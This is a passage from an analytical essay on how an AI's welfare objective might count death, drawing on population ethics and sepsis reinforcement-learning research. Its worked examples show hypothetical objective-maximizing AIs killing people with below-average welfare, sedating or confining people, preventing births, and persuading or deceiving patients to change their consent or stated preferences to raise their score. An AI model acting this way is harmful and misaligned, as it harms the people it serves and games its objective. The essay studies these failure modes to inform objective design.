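Schneider objects to negative weights altogether. He imagines a patient, Alice, whose health has a weight of −0.1. A new treatment would give her ten more years at no extra cost. Under the standard calculation, those years are a loss of 1 QALY, so she should not get the treatment, even if she badly wants it. Schneider proposes that extending a life should never count as a loss. But if a designer did this by replacing every negative number with zero, Cal's improvement from −2 to −0.5 would have no value in the calculation, and the AI would have no reason to treat him.

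### Survival as a reward in intensive care

Medical researchers already train reinforcement learning systems with a penalty for death. The best-known case concerns sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. The system in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) learned from American hospital records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, choosing among 25 combinations every four hours. Each patient's record ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. The system made no decisions about real patients.

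In Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, its developers defended this reward against critics who wanted more attention to short-term goals such as blood pressure. They had chosen survival at 90 days, they wrote, because "this is what matters to patients". They also cited studies in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival later on. I find no reason to doubt them on that point, and

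 a treatment that improves a patient's readings can clearly still do harm.

But survival at 90 days does not measure the condition a patient survives in, and a death on day 91 counts as a success. The system also discounted by 1% per four-hour step, so postponing an inevitable death by a day changed the penalty from −100 to about −94. In the model, that alone was a weak reason to prolong dying.

The developers also left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, since those doctors were no longer trying to maximize survival. This was sensible for learning how to save lives, but it removed the cases in which stopping might have been right. Including them would not have helped much, because all of these patients died and their cases would have received −100.

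Newer systems mostly add to this reward. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a model to decide when to start a second blood-pressure drug. Their reward combined death in hospital with blood pressure, organ function, lactate (a chemical sign of poor circulation) and the dose of the first drug. In records from other hospitals, the model would have started the second drug in 87% of patients, while doctors had started it in 31%. Patients whose care matched the model's advice had about 19% lower odds of dying, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted every part of the reward equally. They had no data on how well survivors could think or function afterwards.

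*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses a reward of +15 for survival, −15 for death and −10 for violating sepsis guidelines. The −15 would apply even if a patient chose comfort care and died peacefully. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls the plain reward for survival a widely used baseline and compares it with a reward learned from clinical notes.

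One criticism is that survival is a noisy signal. *medR* (2026) points out that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. It adds that simply maximizing survival may move patients away from wellbeing. Its own reward tracks the patient's immediate physiology and leaves out death, which the paper uses only to check whether the reward leads to good treatment. This reward may well teach a system more about medicine, but it measures physiology rather than welfare, and the 2019 warning about short-term measures also applies to it.

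Two of the original system's developers make a more basic criticism. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (2026), Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues argue that sepsis is the natural end of life for some frail or very ill patients. Current models cannot distinguish these patients from those whom treatment could save, and labelling every death a failure in the records biases the models towards more aggressive care. They want future systems to consider advance directives and patients' stated preferences, but they also stress that withholding a useful system could lead to deaths.

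### Confined, sedated and alive

Outside a hospital, an AI could prolong lives by controlling how people live. In one familiar thought experiment, an AI told to keep people safe confines and sedates them. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) collects similar cases under the name "perverse instantiation", which means fulfilling the wording of a goal in a way its designers never intended. It attributes one example to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI makes people smile by paralysing their facial muscles, and another to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which an AI makes everyone happy through forced lobotomies. The AIs in those two examples pursue happiness, but a penalty on death can lead an AI to confine and sedate people even when it measures welfare correctly.

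Suppose Ben would live ten more years at a welfare of +4, and sedation would reduce his welfare to 0 but protect him from accidents and illness. Under the zero rule, the AI would never sedate him, since any number of years at 0 adds up to 0. With a floor of −5, each free year is worth 9 points more than a year dead, and each sedated year is worth 5 points more. Ten free years therefore add 90 points, and the AI would sedate Ben if that kept him alive for more than 18 years. For Ana, the threshold would be 26 years.

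Aliman and Kester suggest that crude measures of happiness are part of the problem, and that a psychologically richer measure of well-being would rule out the lobotomies. A richer measure would also help Ben, because it would probably score sedation well below 0. At −3, sedation would have to keep him alive for more than 45 years to be justified. But a large enough gain in lifespan would still justify it as long as his sedated life stayed above the floor.

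### Letting people set their own floor

One possible fix is to replace the −5 with the welfare level below which each person would rather be dead. If that level is −3 for Cal, the AI has a reason to keep him alive at −2. If it is −1, the AI has no such reason.

There is good evidence that people are bad at judging whether someone else's health is worse than death. In the older British value set, 84 of the 243 possible health states score below zero, meaning worse than dead. In Sweden, about 45,000 people valued their own current health, and Schneider reports that even the worst state in the resulting set has a weight of 0.34. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, surveyed Swedes aged 65 and over and found 115 whose health scored below zero on the British set. About 45% of them called themselves happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied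 with their lives. The sample is small, and people in the worst health may be less likely to return a postal questionnaire, but it is hard to believe that most of these people would have been better off dead.

Personal floors cause new problems when the AI adds them up, though. Suppose Ana would rather be dead than live below 0, while Ben would accept anything down to −6. If an extra year would have a welfare of 8 for Ana and 4 for Ben, the AI counts it as a gain of 8 for Ana and 10 for Ben, so it gives a scarce treatment to Ben even though Ana's year would go twice as well. The AI would also prevent the births of the people who would be most attached to life. If Dee would grow up to accept life down to −5, the AI would count each of Dee's 90 dead years as −5 and prevent the birth. If Dee would accept nothing below 0, those years would count as 0 and the AI would allow it.

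The AI could also gain by changing people's minds. Everyone eventually dies, so persuading Ben to raise his floor from −6 to 0 would save 6 points for each of his 90 dead years. Some health economists worry that patients rate their lives highly only because they have lowered their expectations. Schneider replies that it would be absurd to tell people who value their lives that they are mistaken. That seems right for patients who have adapted to illness, but it is much less convincing when the AI can influence people's answers and would score higher by doing so.

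### Respecting refusals

Cal could also have the right to refuse treatment. Schneider assumes that patients may decline life-extending treatment or stop it at any time, and an AI could be required to obey such refusals whatever the effect on its score. If Cal refused, the AI could not treat him even with a floor of −5, which would prevent the most obvious case of forced prolongation.

Requiring Cal's consent still leaves the AI with its reasons for keeping him alive. If a treatment would give him 20 more years at −2, his consent is worth 60 points, and the AI could sacrifice up to that much of other people's welfare to get it. It could wear him down, hide the worst of his prognosis, or sedate him for some other reason before he could refuse. The designer would need rules against each of these, and rules for patients who cannot speak for themselves. Schneider thinks decisions for those patients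 should depend on what they would have decided, which is easier to determine if they left an advance directive.

It would be worse if the designer instead cancelled the charge for anyone who died after refusing treatment. If Ben dies in ten years without having refused treatment, he contributes 40 − 450 = −410. If he refuses it just before he dies, he contributes +40, so the AI would gain 450 points by persuading him to refuse. It would gain 410 even if it persuaded him to refuse now and he died at once, because he would then contribute 0.

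A right of refusal does little to stop the AI from preventing births. Parents could refuse contraception, but the AI could still make fertility treatment hard to get or keep family homes scarce. With a floor of −5 for everyone who has lived, the AI would gain 420 points for each birth like Dee's that it prevented.

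## What happens if the dead are left out of the count, or kept in it?

The zero rule and a negative floor both assign a welfare number to each dead person. Exclusion assigns none, which has some appeal because a dead person has no welfare to measure. If the objective sums welfare, exclusion and the zero rule give the same result, because adding zeros to the total welfare of the living, S, still gives S.

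Excluding the dead usually gives a different average from counting them at zero welfare (the zero rule). If n people are alive with total welfare S and d are dead, the average is S/n under exclusion and S/(n + d) under the zero rule. These match only if nobody is dead or S is zero. The two rules can also give different minimums, which a Rawlsian function uses as its score. If the worst-off living person has positive welfare m, exclusion gives m but the zero rule gives 0, because the dead are now the worst off. If m is zero or negative, both rules give m.

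Here are the scores for Ana, Ben and Cal in a single year.

| Who is alive | Sum (both rules) | Average, exclusion | Average, zero rule | Minimum, exclusion | Minimum, zero rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Cal | 10 | 3.33 | 3.33 | −2 | −2 |
| Ana and Ben | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ana | 8 | 8 | 2.67 | 8 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Under the zero rule, the average is the sum divided by three, so the AI kills Cal and spares Ben, as before. Under exclusion, it kills both. If nobody is alive, the average under exclusion is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, set empty worlds aside for this reason, but a programmer has to give them some value. If that value is 0, the AI raises its score by killing everyone whenever the average would otherwise stay negative.

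### Killing to raise an average

If n people have an average welfare of a, the death of someone with welfare w changes the average of the living by (a − w)/(n − 1). The AI therefore gains by killing anyone below the average, however good that person's life is. At first it has no reason to kill Ben, because his +4 is above the average of 3.33 and his death would lower it to 3. Once Cal is dead, the average is 6 and Ben is below it. Each such killing raises the average, so the AI has a reason to continue until everyone left is equally well off.

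Killing someone can raise the average even if his life is excellent. If everyone's welfare were 100 points higher, Cal would be at +98, but killing him would still raise the average by 2.67. In the original case, treating Cal could match that gain only if it lifted him from −2 to +6, which would leave him better off than Ben.

The AI also prevents births. With all three adults alive, Dee's birth would lower the average from 3.33 to 3.25, although Dee's life would be good. If only Ana were left, Dee's birth would lower the average from 8 to 5.5.

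Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, points out that killing usually has serious side effects, and prefers to state the objection without mentioning killing, saying that on this view things get better when a person with below-average welfare dies early. Side effects would protect Cal if his death reduced Ana and Ben's combined welfare by more than 5.33 points a year. But the AI could act on this incentive without killing anyone, by sending fewer ambulances to poor districts or neglecting research into diseases that make people miserable before they die.

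### The worst-off person

Under exclusion, maximizing the minimum endangers Cal most, even though a designer might choose that objective to protect people like him. Killing him raises the minimum from −2 to 4, and killing Ben as well raises it to 8. A treatment that brought Cal to 3 would raise the minimum only to 3, so the AI would still prefer to kill him.

Counting the dead at zero caps the minimum at 0 after one death. This removes the reason to kill Ben, but also any reason to improve a life that is already above zero. Whole-life accounting also fails, because it gives the AI a reason to kill Cal. His lifetime welfare of −80 is the lowest of the three, and killing him now would raise it to −60. If the count includes everyone who has ever lived, the worst life in history permanently caps the score, and the AI's only remaining aim is to avoid creating a worse one.

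A softer rule counts everyone but gives less weight to people who rank higher in welfare. Tarsney and Thomas examine a version in which the weight falls by a constant percentage with each rank. Suppose it falls by 10%, and 44 people in the past had lifetime welfare of 100. Adding a person at 99 lowers the score, even if a million other people had welfare of 1. The newcomer moves each of the 44 up one rank, which reduces their weight by 10%, and this loss is slightly larger than what the new life adds. Tarsney and Thomas call this the "Snobbish Conclusion" and say it seems crazy.

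### Three objectives for a transformative AI

Growiec and Prettner consider the same choice for a transformative AI, one that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they describe three welfare functions that the AI might maximize. All three add up utility over time, with a discount for later years and for the chance that humanity has died out by then.

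- In the Benthamite case, the AI multiplies utility by the number of people.
- In the Millian case, it maximizes average utility and ignores the number of people.
- In the Rawlsian case, it maximizes the utility of the person who consumes least.

A more general formula multiplies utility by N^ν, where N is the population and the exponent ν lies between 0 and 1. The Benthamite case has ν = 1 and the other two have ν = 0. A separate parameter sets the penalty for inequality. For one year of the example, the score is N^ν times the average welfare of the living, which equals their total welfare when ν = 1. The AI kills Cal at every value of ν in the range. It also kills Ben if ν is below about 0.42, because Ana alone then scores higher than Ana and Ben together. With Ana and Ben alive, the AI would favour Dee's birth only if ν were above about 0.45.

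The Benthamite case leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, while Growiec and Prettner's warning about birth control and killing applies to the Millian case. That warning holds only if utility depends on consumption per person. But they describe C, the consumption in their formulas, as humanity's total, which would make the Millian score independent of population size.

Full automation strengthens this incentive to reduce the population. In Growiec and Prettner's model, output then depends almost entirely on machines, so an extra person consumes a share without adding much to production. If machines produce 1,000 units, 100 people can have 10 each, but 50 people can have 20 each. The Rawlsian AI has the same incentive, because with equal sharing the poorest person's share also rises from 10 to 20. Growiec and Prettner discuss only how that AI would redistribute among a fixed number of people.

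Economists can usually treat the exponent ν as a technical detail. If the population grows at a constant rate g whatever the planner does, including ν is equivalent to replacing the discount rate ρ with ρ − νg. With a discount rate of 2% and population growth of 1%, the Millian planner discounts at 2% and the Benthamite planner at 1%. Growiec and Prettner use this equivalence to cover several welfare functions with one set of simulations. The equivalence fails when an AI controls births and deaths, because ν then determines whether Ben lives.

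### Keeping the dead in the average

The obvious fix is to average lifetime welfare over everyone who has lived, including the dead. If Ana, Ben and Cal live out their ten years, their lifetime totals of 320, 160 and −80 average 133.3. Killing Ben now cuts his total to 120 but leaves him in the count, so the average falls to 120. Ben is safer than when the dead are left out, because the AI can no longer raise the average by removing him from the count.

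In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) give this as a reason to judge complete histories instead of single periods. Grill makes the same argument in reply to critics of averaging.

Killing Cal still raises the average, from 133.3 to 140, because the number of people counted is fixed and any rise in the total therefore raises the average. Grill finds it intuitive that an early death makes things better in such a case, but adds that this does not mean anyone should cause it. An AI that simply maximizes the average has no rule against causing it.

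The AI might also kill Ben if he would be Dee's father. Dee's birth would lower the average from 133.3 to 107.5, while killing Ben to prevent it would lower the average only to 120. The AI would prefer contraception, but it would kill him if no gentler method worked. Whole-life accounting was supposed to stop the AI from killing people with good lives, but in this case it would not.

### Ancient Egypt

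The average of 133.3 leaves out everyone who died before Ana, Ben and Cal were born. Suppose there were 100 such people, each with a lifetime welfare of zero. The average is then 400/103, or 3.88, and Dee's birth raises it to 430/104, or 4.13. The AI now has a reason to bring about a birth it would otherwise have prevented, though nothing about Dee or the three adults has changed. Eleven such lives would be enough to reverse the decision. If each past life had a lifetime welfare of 40 instead, no number of them would reverse it.

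If the average view counts the dead, the value of having a child depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. New discoveries in Egyptology could then show that a birth everyone had welcomed made the world worse. McMahan raised this objection in *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), and Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gave it the Egyptian form that philosophers now use. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023), Tarsney, Geruso and Spears think the welfare of ancient Egyptians is obviously irrelevant to the decision whether to have a baby.

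A defender could reply that the AI would use its best estimate of past welfare, just as it estimates everything else. That addresses the missing records, but it doesn't explain why the past should matter to the decision. The AI's choices would also depend on an estimate nobody can check. Changing the figure for lifetime welfare in the Old Kingdom from 20 to 40 could turn an AI that encourages births like Dee's into one that prevents them.

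Blackorby and colleagues give a smaller example. A single parent has a disabled child and can either spend resources on that child or have a second child and spend them on the second. The first option gives the parent a lifetime welfare of 6 and the child 5. The second gives the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead. If Euclid's lifetime welfare was 4, the average is 5 under the first option and 4 under the second, so helping the existing child is better. If Euclid's was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having the second child is better.

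They add that if one disregards Euclid altogether, the averages are 3.7 and 3, but those are the averages with Euclid counted at zero. Leaving him out gives 5.5 and 4. Helping the existing child gives the higher average either way, so the mistake doesn't affect their argument, but it shows how easily even specialists can confuse exclusion with the zero rule.

### Making the dead irrelevant

One response is to require that the dead make no difference. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, adopt an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead. Under this axiom, the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on how well people's lives went if those lives are already over and have the same birth dates, lengths and lifetime welfare in both outcomes. Euclid is such a person, so the parent could ignore him.

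Although the axiom covers only the dead, it makes the welfare of everyone a decision does not affect irrelevant if we also assume that two outcomes are equally good when the same people have the same lifetime welfare in both. Under that assumption, birth dates don't matter in themselves. We can therefore imagine that the unaffected people, even those alive today or in the distant future, were born early enough to be dead already. The axiom makes their welfare irrelevant in the imagined case, and since only birth dates differ, their welfare must be irrelevant in the real case too.

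Together with some standard conditions such as impartiality, this leads to adding up how far each person's lifetime welfare exceeds a fixed critical level. That level is the lifetime welfare a new life must exceed for adding it to make the outcome better. Welfare may first be adjusted to give priority to people who are badly off. The average view fails because its critical level is the average, which depends on the welfare of the dead. Maximizing the minimum fails too. If Euclid's life was worse than any in the parent's family, both of the parent's options have the same minimum, but if it was better than all of them, helping the existing child is the better option, with a minimum of 5 rather than 0.

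The 1995 paper also shows that the approach rules out social discounting. A discount on later years, like the one in Growiec and Prettner's formulas, counts an outcome as worse if someone lives exactly the same life but is born later. That conflicts with the assumption that outcomes with equal lifetime welfare are equally good.

Blackorby and colleagues argue that an acceptable rule must still take some account of history. Suppose the critical level is 50 and the AI counts only welfare from now on. Ben's remaining ten years are worth 40, so the AI scores his survival at 40 − 50 = −10 and ranks it below his death. Counting his whole life gives 160 − 50 = 110 if he lives and 120 − 50 = 70 if he is killed. His first thirty years must stay in the calculation as long as the AI can still affect the rest of his life.

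*Independence of the Existence of the Dead*, a chapter first printed in 2005, requires that the ranking not depend on whether these dead people ever lived. Blackorby and colleagues had explained in 2001 that a rule could ignore how well the Egyptians lived and still give weight to how many of them there were. They imagine colonists who settle a distant planet and lose all contact with Earth. Unless the rule ignores the existence of unaffected people, the colonists cannot rank their own options without knowing how many people live on Earth. Blackorby and colleagues admit that someone could defend caring about the total number of people who ever live, but they find the stronger condition more attractive, partly because nobody has the necessary information.

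### When the past is very large

An AI that keeps the average view and counts all the dead may end up maximizing something close to a sum anyway. Suppose Z people have lived in the past with average lifetime welfare c, and an option leads to n further people. The average over everyone is then

c + V/(n + Z),

where V is the sum of the amounts by which the n people's lifetime welfare exceeds c, with shortfalls counted as negative. If Z is much larger than n, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the AI chooses the option with the highest V. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view converges in this way to a critical-level theory whose critical level is c. They also give a formula for how large the past must be. For Dee's birth and past lives at zero, it gives 10.33, which is why the eleventh life reversed the decision.

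About 100 billion people have ever lived, most of them now dead. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people have welfare of 1, and an AI can either double their welfare or create new people with welfare of 1.5. If the AI maximizes average welfare and leaves out the dead, it will choose doubling however many new people it could create. If it also counts 100 billion past lives at zero welfare, creating about 7.6 billion new people is enough to beat doubling. On the total view, it would take about 6.7 billion. An averaging AI that seemed likely to keep the population small would therefore expand it almost as readily as one that maximizes total welfare, once the dead are counted.

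The past population is even larger if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas estimate, very conservatively, that 660 quadrillion mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. They suspect the average welfare of small wild animals is slightly below zero. An AI that included these animals in its average could therefore favour creating people whose lives were slightly bad, as long as those lives were better than the average.

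They present all this as a first case for taking the result seriously, not as proof that the past population is large enough to matter in every decision. It may well be too small to matter in the largest ones. They cite an estimate that a civilization spread across the stars could support 10^32 human lives of a century each. Even hundreds of quadrillions of past lives would hardly affect the average with that many people, so the AI would again prefer a small, happy population to a huge, less happy one.

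The designer could tell the AI to ignore the past and average welfare only over the people its actions might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. They also show that it can lead to pointless harm, with an example that applies equally to one AI choosing at two different times. The AI must first create either one person with welfare 0, who will be dead before its second choice, or one person with welfare −1, who will still be alive then. It must then create either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

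If the AI creates the person at 0, it will no longer count that life when it makes the second choice, so it will choose one person at 6 over three at 5. The average over both stages will then be 3. If it creates the person at −1, it will still count that life, and adding three people at 5 will give a better average than adding one at 6. The average will then be 3.5. The AI foresees this and creates the person at −1 to influence its own later choice, even though creating the person at 0 and then three people at 5 would give an average of 3.75. An AI that could bind itself to a plan might avoid the problem, but only by counting someone its objective would later exclude.

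### Averages by year of birth

Few people have defended the average view, although the economist John Harsanyi did. Grill thinks philosophers have dismissed it too quickly. A high total might come from a flourishing population or from a vast number of people with lives barely worth living, whereas a high average means that many people are doing well. Many people also feel that the number of future people doesn't matter much, as long as humanity continues and there are enough people for rich and varied lives.

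Grill's version averages the lifetime welfare of everyone born in a given year, then adds up the yearly averages. Ancient Egyptians no longer affect the value of Dee's birth, because they belong to other years. The year of birth matters because the AI cannot change it by killing someone. Suppose instead that a life counted in every year it lasted, and that the population was two people born in the same year. One lives to 80 with lifetime welfare of 90. The other can live to 80 with welfare of 50, or die at 70 with welfare of 48. The earlier death would raise the score by 130, because the less happy life would pull down the average for ten fewer years.

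Growiec and Prettner cite Grill for their Millian case, but their formula uses utility at each moment. Grill uses lifetime welfare instead, to avoid rewarding early deaths.

The new rule still lets the AI gain by changing when people are born. If Dee is the only child born in a year, the birth adds 30. If three other children born that year will have the same lifetime totals as Ana, Ben and Cal, Dee's birth subtracts about 26. Grill would smooth the averages over about 30 years, mainly to deal with years when nobody is born.

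Tarsney and colleagues show that the rule can favour making everyone worse off. In their example, two people with welfare of 21 and 31 are born in one period and a third with 11 is born in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to a score of 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone's welfare is 1 lower, the averages become 30 and 15, and the score rises to 45. This would have little practical importance for most governments, but an AI that managed fertility treatment could choose birth dates on a large scale. Tarsney and colleagues also point out that a form of the Egypt objection remains, because an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider Egyptians born in the same year.

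Averaging can also favour creating bad lives over good ones. If ten people have welfare of 10, adding one person at −1 gives an average of 9, while adding two people at 1 gives 8.5. Grill accepts that this is a serious objection. Grill is also willing to say that a benefit to someone born in 2207 matters half as much if twice as many people are born that year, but finds the same claim implausible about people alive today. Grill therefore limits averaging to future people whose lives will be good, so Ana, Ben and Cal would need a different rule.

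## Do the dead have interests that an AI should serve?

The designer could instead work out how much Ben loses by dying and assign that loss to him while he is alive, rather than enter a welfare number for the years after his death. This makes sense only if death can be bad for the person who dies, which philosophers have disputed since antiquity.

### Can death harm the person who dies?

Epicurus argued in *Letter to Menoeceus* that death is nothing to the living, who are not dead, or to the dead, who no longer exist. His reason was that good and bad require awareness, which death ends. In the version of the argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), only experiences are good or bad in themselves, and being dead is not an experience. Anything else is bad for us only if it causes bad experiences, and being dead causes none. A painful process of dying can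 still be bad, because people experience it. *Death and the Value of Life* (McMahan, 1988) identifies a further assumption, that people can suffer a misfortune only if they exist at the time.

An AI that accepted this argument would count a painless killing as no loss to Ana, so it would kill her to give Ben one extra point of welfare. It would also have no reason to kill Cal for his own sake, since death could not benefit him.

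Most philosophers who think death can harm people accept the deprivation account, on which death is bad for people when it takes away good life they would otherwise have had. *Death's Distinctive Harm* describes a consensus around this account. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) imagines an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant. The patient does not mind, but most of us would think something terrible had happened to the adult. If a loss can be bad for someone who never feels it, death can be bad for people even if they feel nothing afterwards.

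One can accept this and still agree with Epicurus that only experiences matter in themselves. Sedation is good for a patient before surgery because it prevents pain, but would be bad before a party because it would prevent pleasure. Death can also be bad because it prevents pleasure. Broome (2008) concludes in *What is your life worth?* that Epicurus's own hedonism implies that death normally harms people.

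It is harder to say when the harm happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a corpse, like a bag of concrete, has no welfare level, not even zero. Neil Feit and Ben Bradley nevertheless place the harm in the years the person would have enjoyed, which for Ana means comparing the +8 a year she would have had with 0. Broome answers that death may harm her without harming her at any particular time, because her life as a whole contains less good than it otherwise would have. Whole-life accounting can record that loss without giving her a welfare level after death.

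Nagel's version also counts against a negative floor. Nagel points out that Bach had more of the good of being alive than Schubert because Bach lived longer, but that Shakespeare has not had more of the evil of death than Proust. A floor of −5 for each year of being dead would put Shakespeare 1,530 points below Proust, because he died 306 years earlier. Nagel also thinks that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma and dying twenty years later without waking. The floor would make the coma 100 points better if a comatose year counted as 0.

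### What each death costs

On the deprivation account, a death costs the person whatever welfare the lost years would have contained.

| Person | Killed now | Killed in five years | Killed a day before dying naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 40 | 0.02 |
| Ben | 40 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Cal | −20 | −10 | −0.005 |

Cal's figures are negative because an earlier death would be better for him, so the account leads to the same conclusion about him as the zero rule.

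If the AI already adds up future welfare, this charge counts the same loss twice. Killing Ana removes ten years at +8 from the sum, which lowers it by 80, and the charge would subtract another 80. Suppose the AI can either save Ben from dying now, which is worth 40, or raise Ana's welfare by 5 a year for ten years, which is worth 50. The plain sum favours helping Ana. With the charge, Ben's death counts as a loss of 80, so the AI saves him. Someone who thinks that saving lives should take priority may welcome that. But double counting also raises the gain from killing Cal from 20 to 40, so the AI would kill him even if grief lowered Ana and Ben's welfare by a total of 30.

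The charge does make a difference if the AI maximizes the average welfare of the living. Once Cal is dead, killing Ben raises the yearly average from 6 to 8, a gain of 20 points over the decade, which a charge of 40 would outweigh. The charge would not protect Cal, because his death would add a credit of 20 as well as raise the average.

A separate penalty for death also needs a baseline for how long the person would otherwise have lived, and the AI's own plans can affect that baseline. If the AI has already arranged for Ana to die next year, killing her now takes away only one year, so the penalty is 8 points. If it could instead keep her alive for another thousand years, the penalty for letting her die in ten would be thousands of points. Nagel found it hard to say how realistic a longer life must be before missing it counts as a misfortune. We think it tragic that Keats died at 25 but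 not that Tolstoy died at 82, yet Nagel did not think this proved Tolstoy's loss insignificant. A plain sum of welfare needs no baseline because it compares the available options directly, scoring Ana's death at 0 now, 8 next year and 80 in ten years.

The last column of the table shows a limit of the whole approach. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan discusses the killing of someone who has one day left to live and will spend it in bed. The killing seems seriously wrong, although the victim loses almost nothing. McMahan explains the wrong as a failure to respect an autonomous person. An AI that considered only what victims lose by dying would kill Ana on her last day for a benefit of 0.03.

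### Death at different ages

If the harm of a death is simply the good life it takes away, the worst time to die is immediately after one begins to exist. McMahan's *Foreword* to *Saving People from the Harm of Death* describes the practical consequences for the Global Burden of Disease Study, which measures the harm that diseases do around the world. The study once used age weights and discounting that could rank an adolescent's death as worse than a newborn's, but it later dropped both. It now counts a newborn's death as substantially worse than a 20-year-old's, and a death just before birth as no loss at all. McMahan objects that the fetus and the newborn are the same individual, so it can hardly matter whether the death comes just before or just after birth.

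McMahan's alternative appeals to time-relative interests. The strength of my interest in a future benefit depends on the benefit's size and on how closely I am now connected to my future self who will receive it. These connections include memories, lasting beliefs, desires and character traits, and the continued working of the same conscious brain. They normally weaken over time, and a newborn has very few to its future self.

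McMahan does not put numbers on these connections, so the weights below are illustrative. Each person would otherwise live to 80 with a welfare of +5 a year.

| Age at death | Welfare lost | Average connection to the lost years | Strength of interest in living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 400 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 20 | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |

The newborn loses the most welfare but has the weakest interest in keeping it. The misfortune of death rises through childhood and falls later in life, which is closer to what most people believe. The weights matter much less for Ana, Ben and Cal, because they are all adults with ten years left. With a weight of 0.9, their charges would be 72, 36 and −18.

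Putting these weights into an AI's objective would be risky because they apply to injuries as well as deaths. Suppose an injury before birth would reduce a child's lifetime welfare by 100 points. At a weight of 0.1, the AI would count that loss as 10 and accept it to spare an adult a loss of 15.

McMahan once replied that injuring a fetus frustrates the strong interests it will later have as a person, whereas a fetus that dies never develops such interests. An AI could therefore give the child's later losses full weight whenever the child will survive. McMahan now thinks this reply often fails. A child born with spina bifida may grow up to have different friends, work, values and a different partner than she would have had without it. She may reasonably prefer the life she has, so the injury may not frustrate her actual interests on balance. McMahan still thinks causing such an injury is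 clearly wrong. He compares it to creating a less well-off person instead of a better-off one, which turns the problem into one about which people to create. A designer could avoid the difficulty by using time-relative interests only to decide whose life to save, but would then need a separate account of injuries.

### Wishes that outlive their holders

Suppose Ben owns an orchard and wants it to remain an orchard after he dies. If an AI cuts down the trees a year after his death, has it harmed him?

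If welfare consists only of experiences, felling the trees has not harmed Ben, because nothing that happens after his death can change what he felt. It is not a harm on the deprivation account either, since it takes no years of life from him. But many philosophers think that fulfilling people's desires is good for them even if they never find out. A father who wants his daughter to be happy gets what he wants if she is happy, even if he has no contact with her. On that view, events after a person's death can matter to their welfare too.

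George Pitcher argued in 1984 that events after death can harm people without changing the past. If someone slanders Ben after his death, it was already true during his life that his reputation would suffer, and this thwarted a desire he had then. On this view, the harm belongs to the years when he cared about his reputation. Joel Feinberg also based the case for posthumous harm on desires, and Thomas Nagel thought that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man. Suppose Ben's lifetime welfare was 200 points, made up of 160 plus 40 from a long and happy retirement. If he wanted an orchard kept and this was worth 5 points to him, felling it after his death would reduce his lifetime welfare to 195.

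 (In the original example, where Ben has no such retirement, it would fall from 160 to 155.)

Ernest Partridge rejected posthumous harm in 1981 because no event after a person's death can change any moment of their life. An event can harm someone by thwarting a desire, he argued, only if it happens while they still have that desire. Partridge thought we could wrong the dead without harming them, while J. S. Taylor denies that we can do either. Parfit answered part of Partridge's objection by distinguishing desires that depend on our continuing to have them from desires that don't. For example, I may want to swim this evening only if I still want to when evening comes, but I want my children to flourish even if I am no longer alive to want it.

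David Velleman has a different objection, which is that we think of how well off someone is now as a fact about the present, not about how the present relates to the future. This is persuasive if welfare is something like Ana's +8 for a year, but less so to anyone who already accepts that the distant daughter's happiness benefits her father. If he can gain from events he will never hear about, it seems arbitrary to stop counting them when he dies.

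An AI could also respect wills for the sake of the living, who make plans and sacrifices on the assumption that others will carry out their wishes. This argument holds even if the dead cannot be harmed, but it gives the AI little reason to keep a promise to a dead person if nobody would find out that the AI had broken it.

### Outvoted by the dead

Suppose a designer accepts Pitcher's argument and tells the AI to satisfy as many wishes as possible, counting the dead and the living equally. If 100 billion people have ever lived and 8 billion are alive now, 92 billion are dead. If 10% of the dead wanted their graves left undisturbed and the rest had no view, those 9.2 billion wishes would outvote everyone now alive on whether to build over old burial grounds. The dead could also decide which religion people practise or whom they may marry, and no argument could change their minds.

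Discounting would reduce their influence but could still leave them with a great deal. If each wish loses 3% of its weight every year after its holder's death, and 60 million people died in every past year (an overestimate for most of history), the dead together would have the weight of about 2 billion living people. At 1% a year, they would have the weight of 6 billion. The rate is also hard to justify, because nothing about Ben's wish changes over time. If the orchard is worth 5 to Ben and the land is worth 4 to the living, an AI using the 3% rate would keep the trees for seven years and fell them in the eighth.

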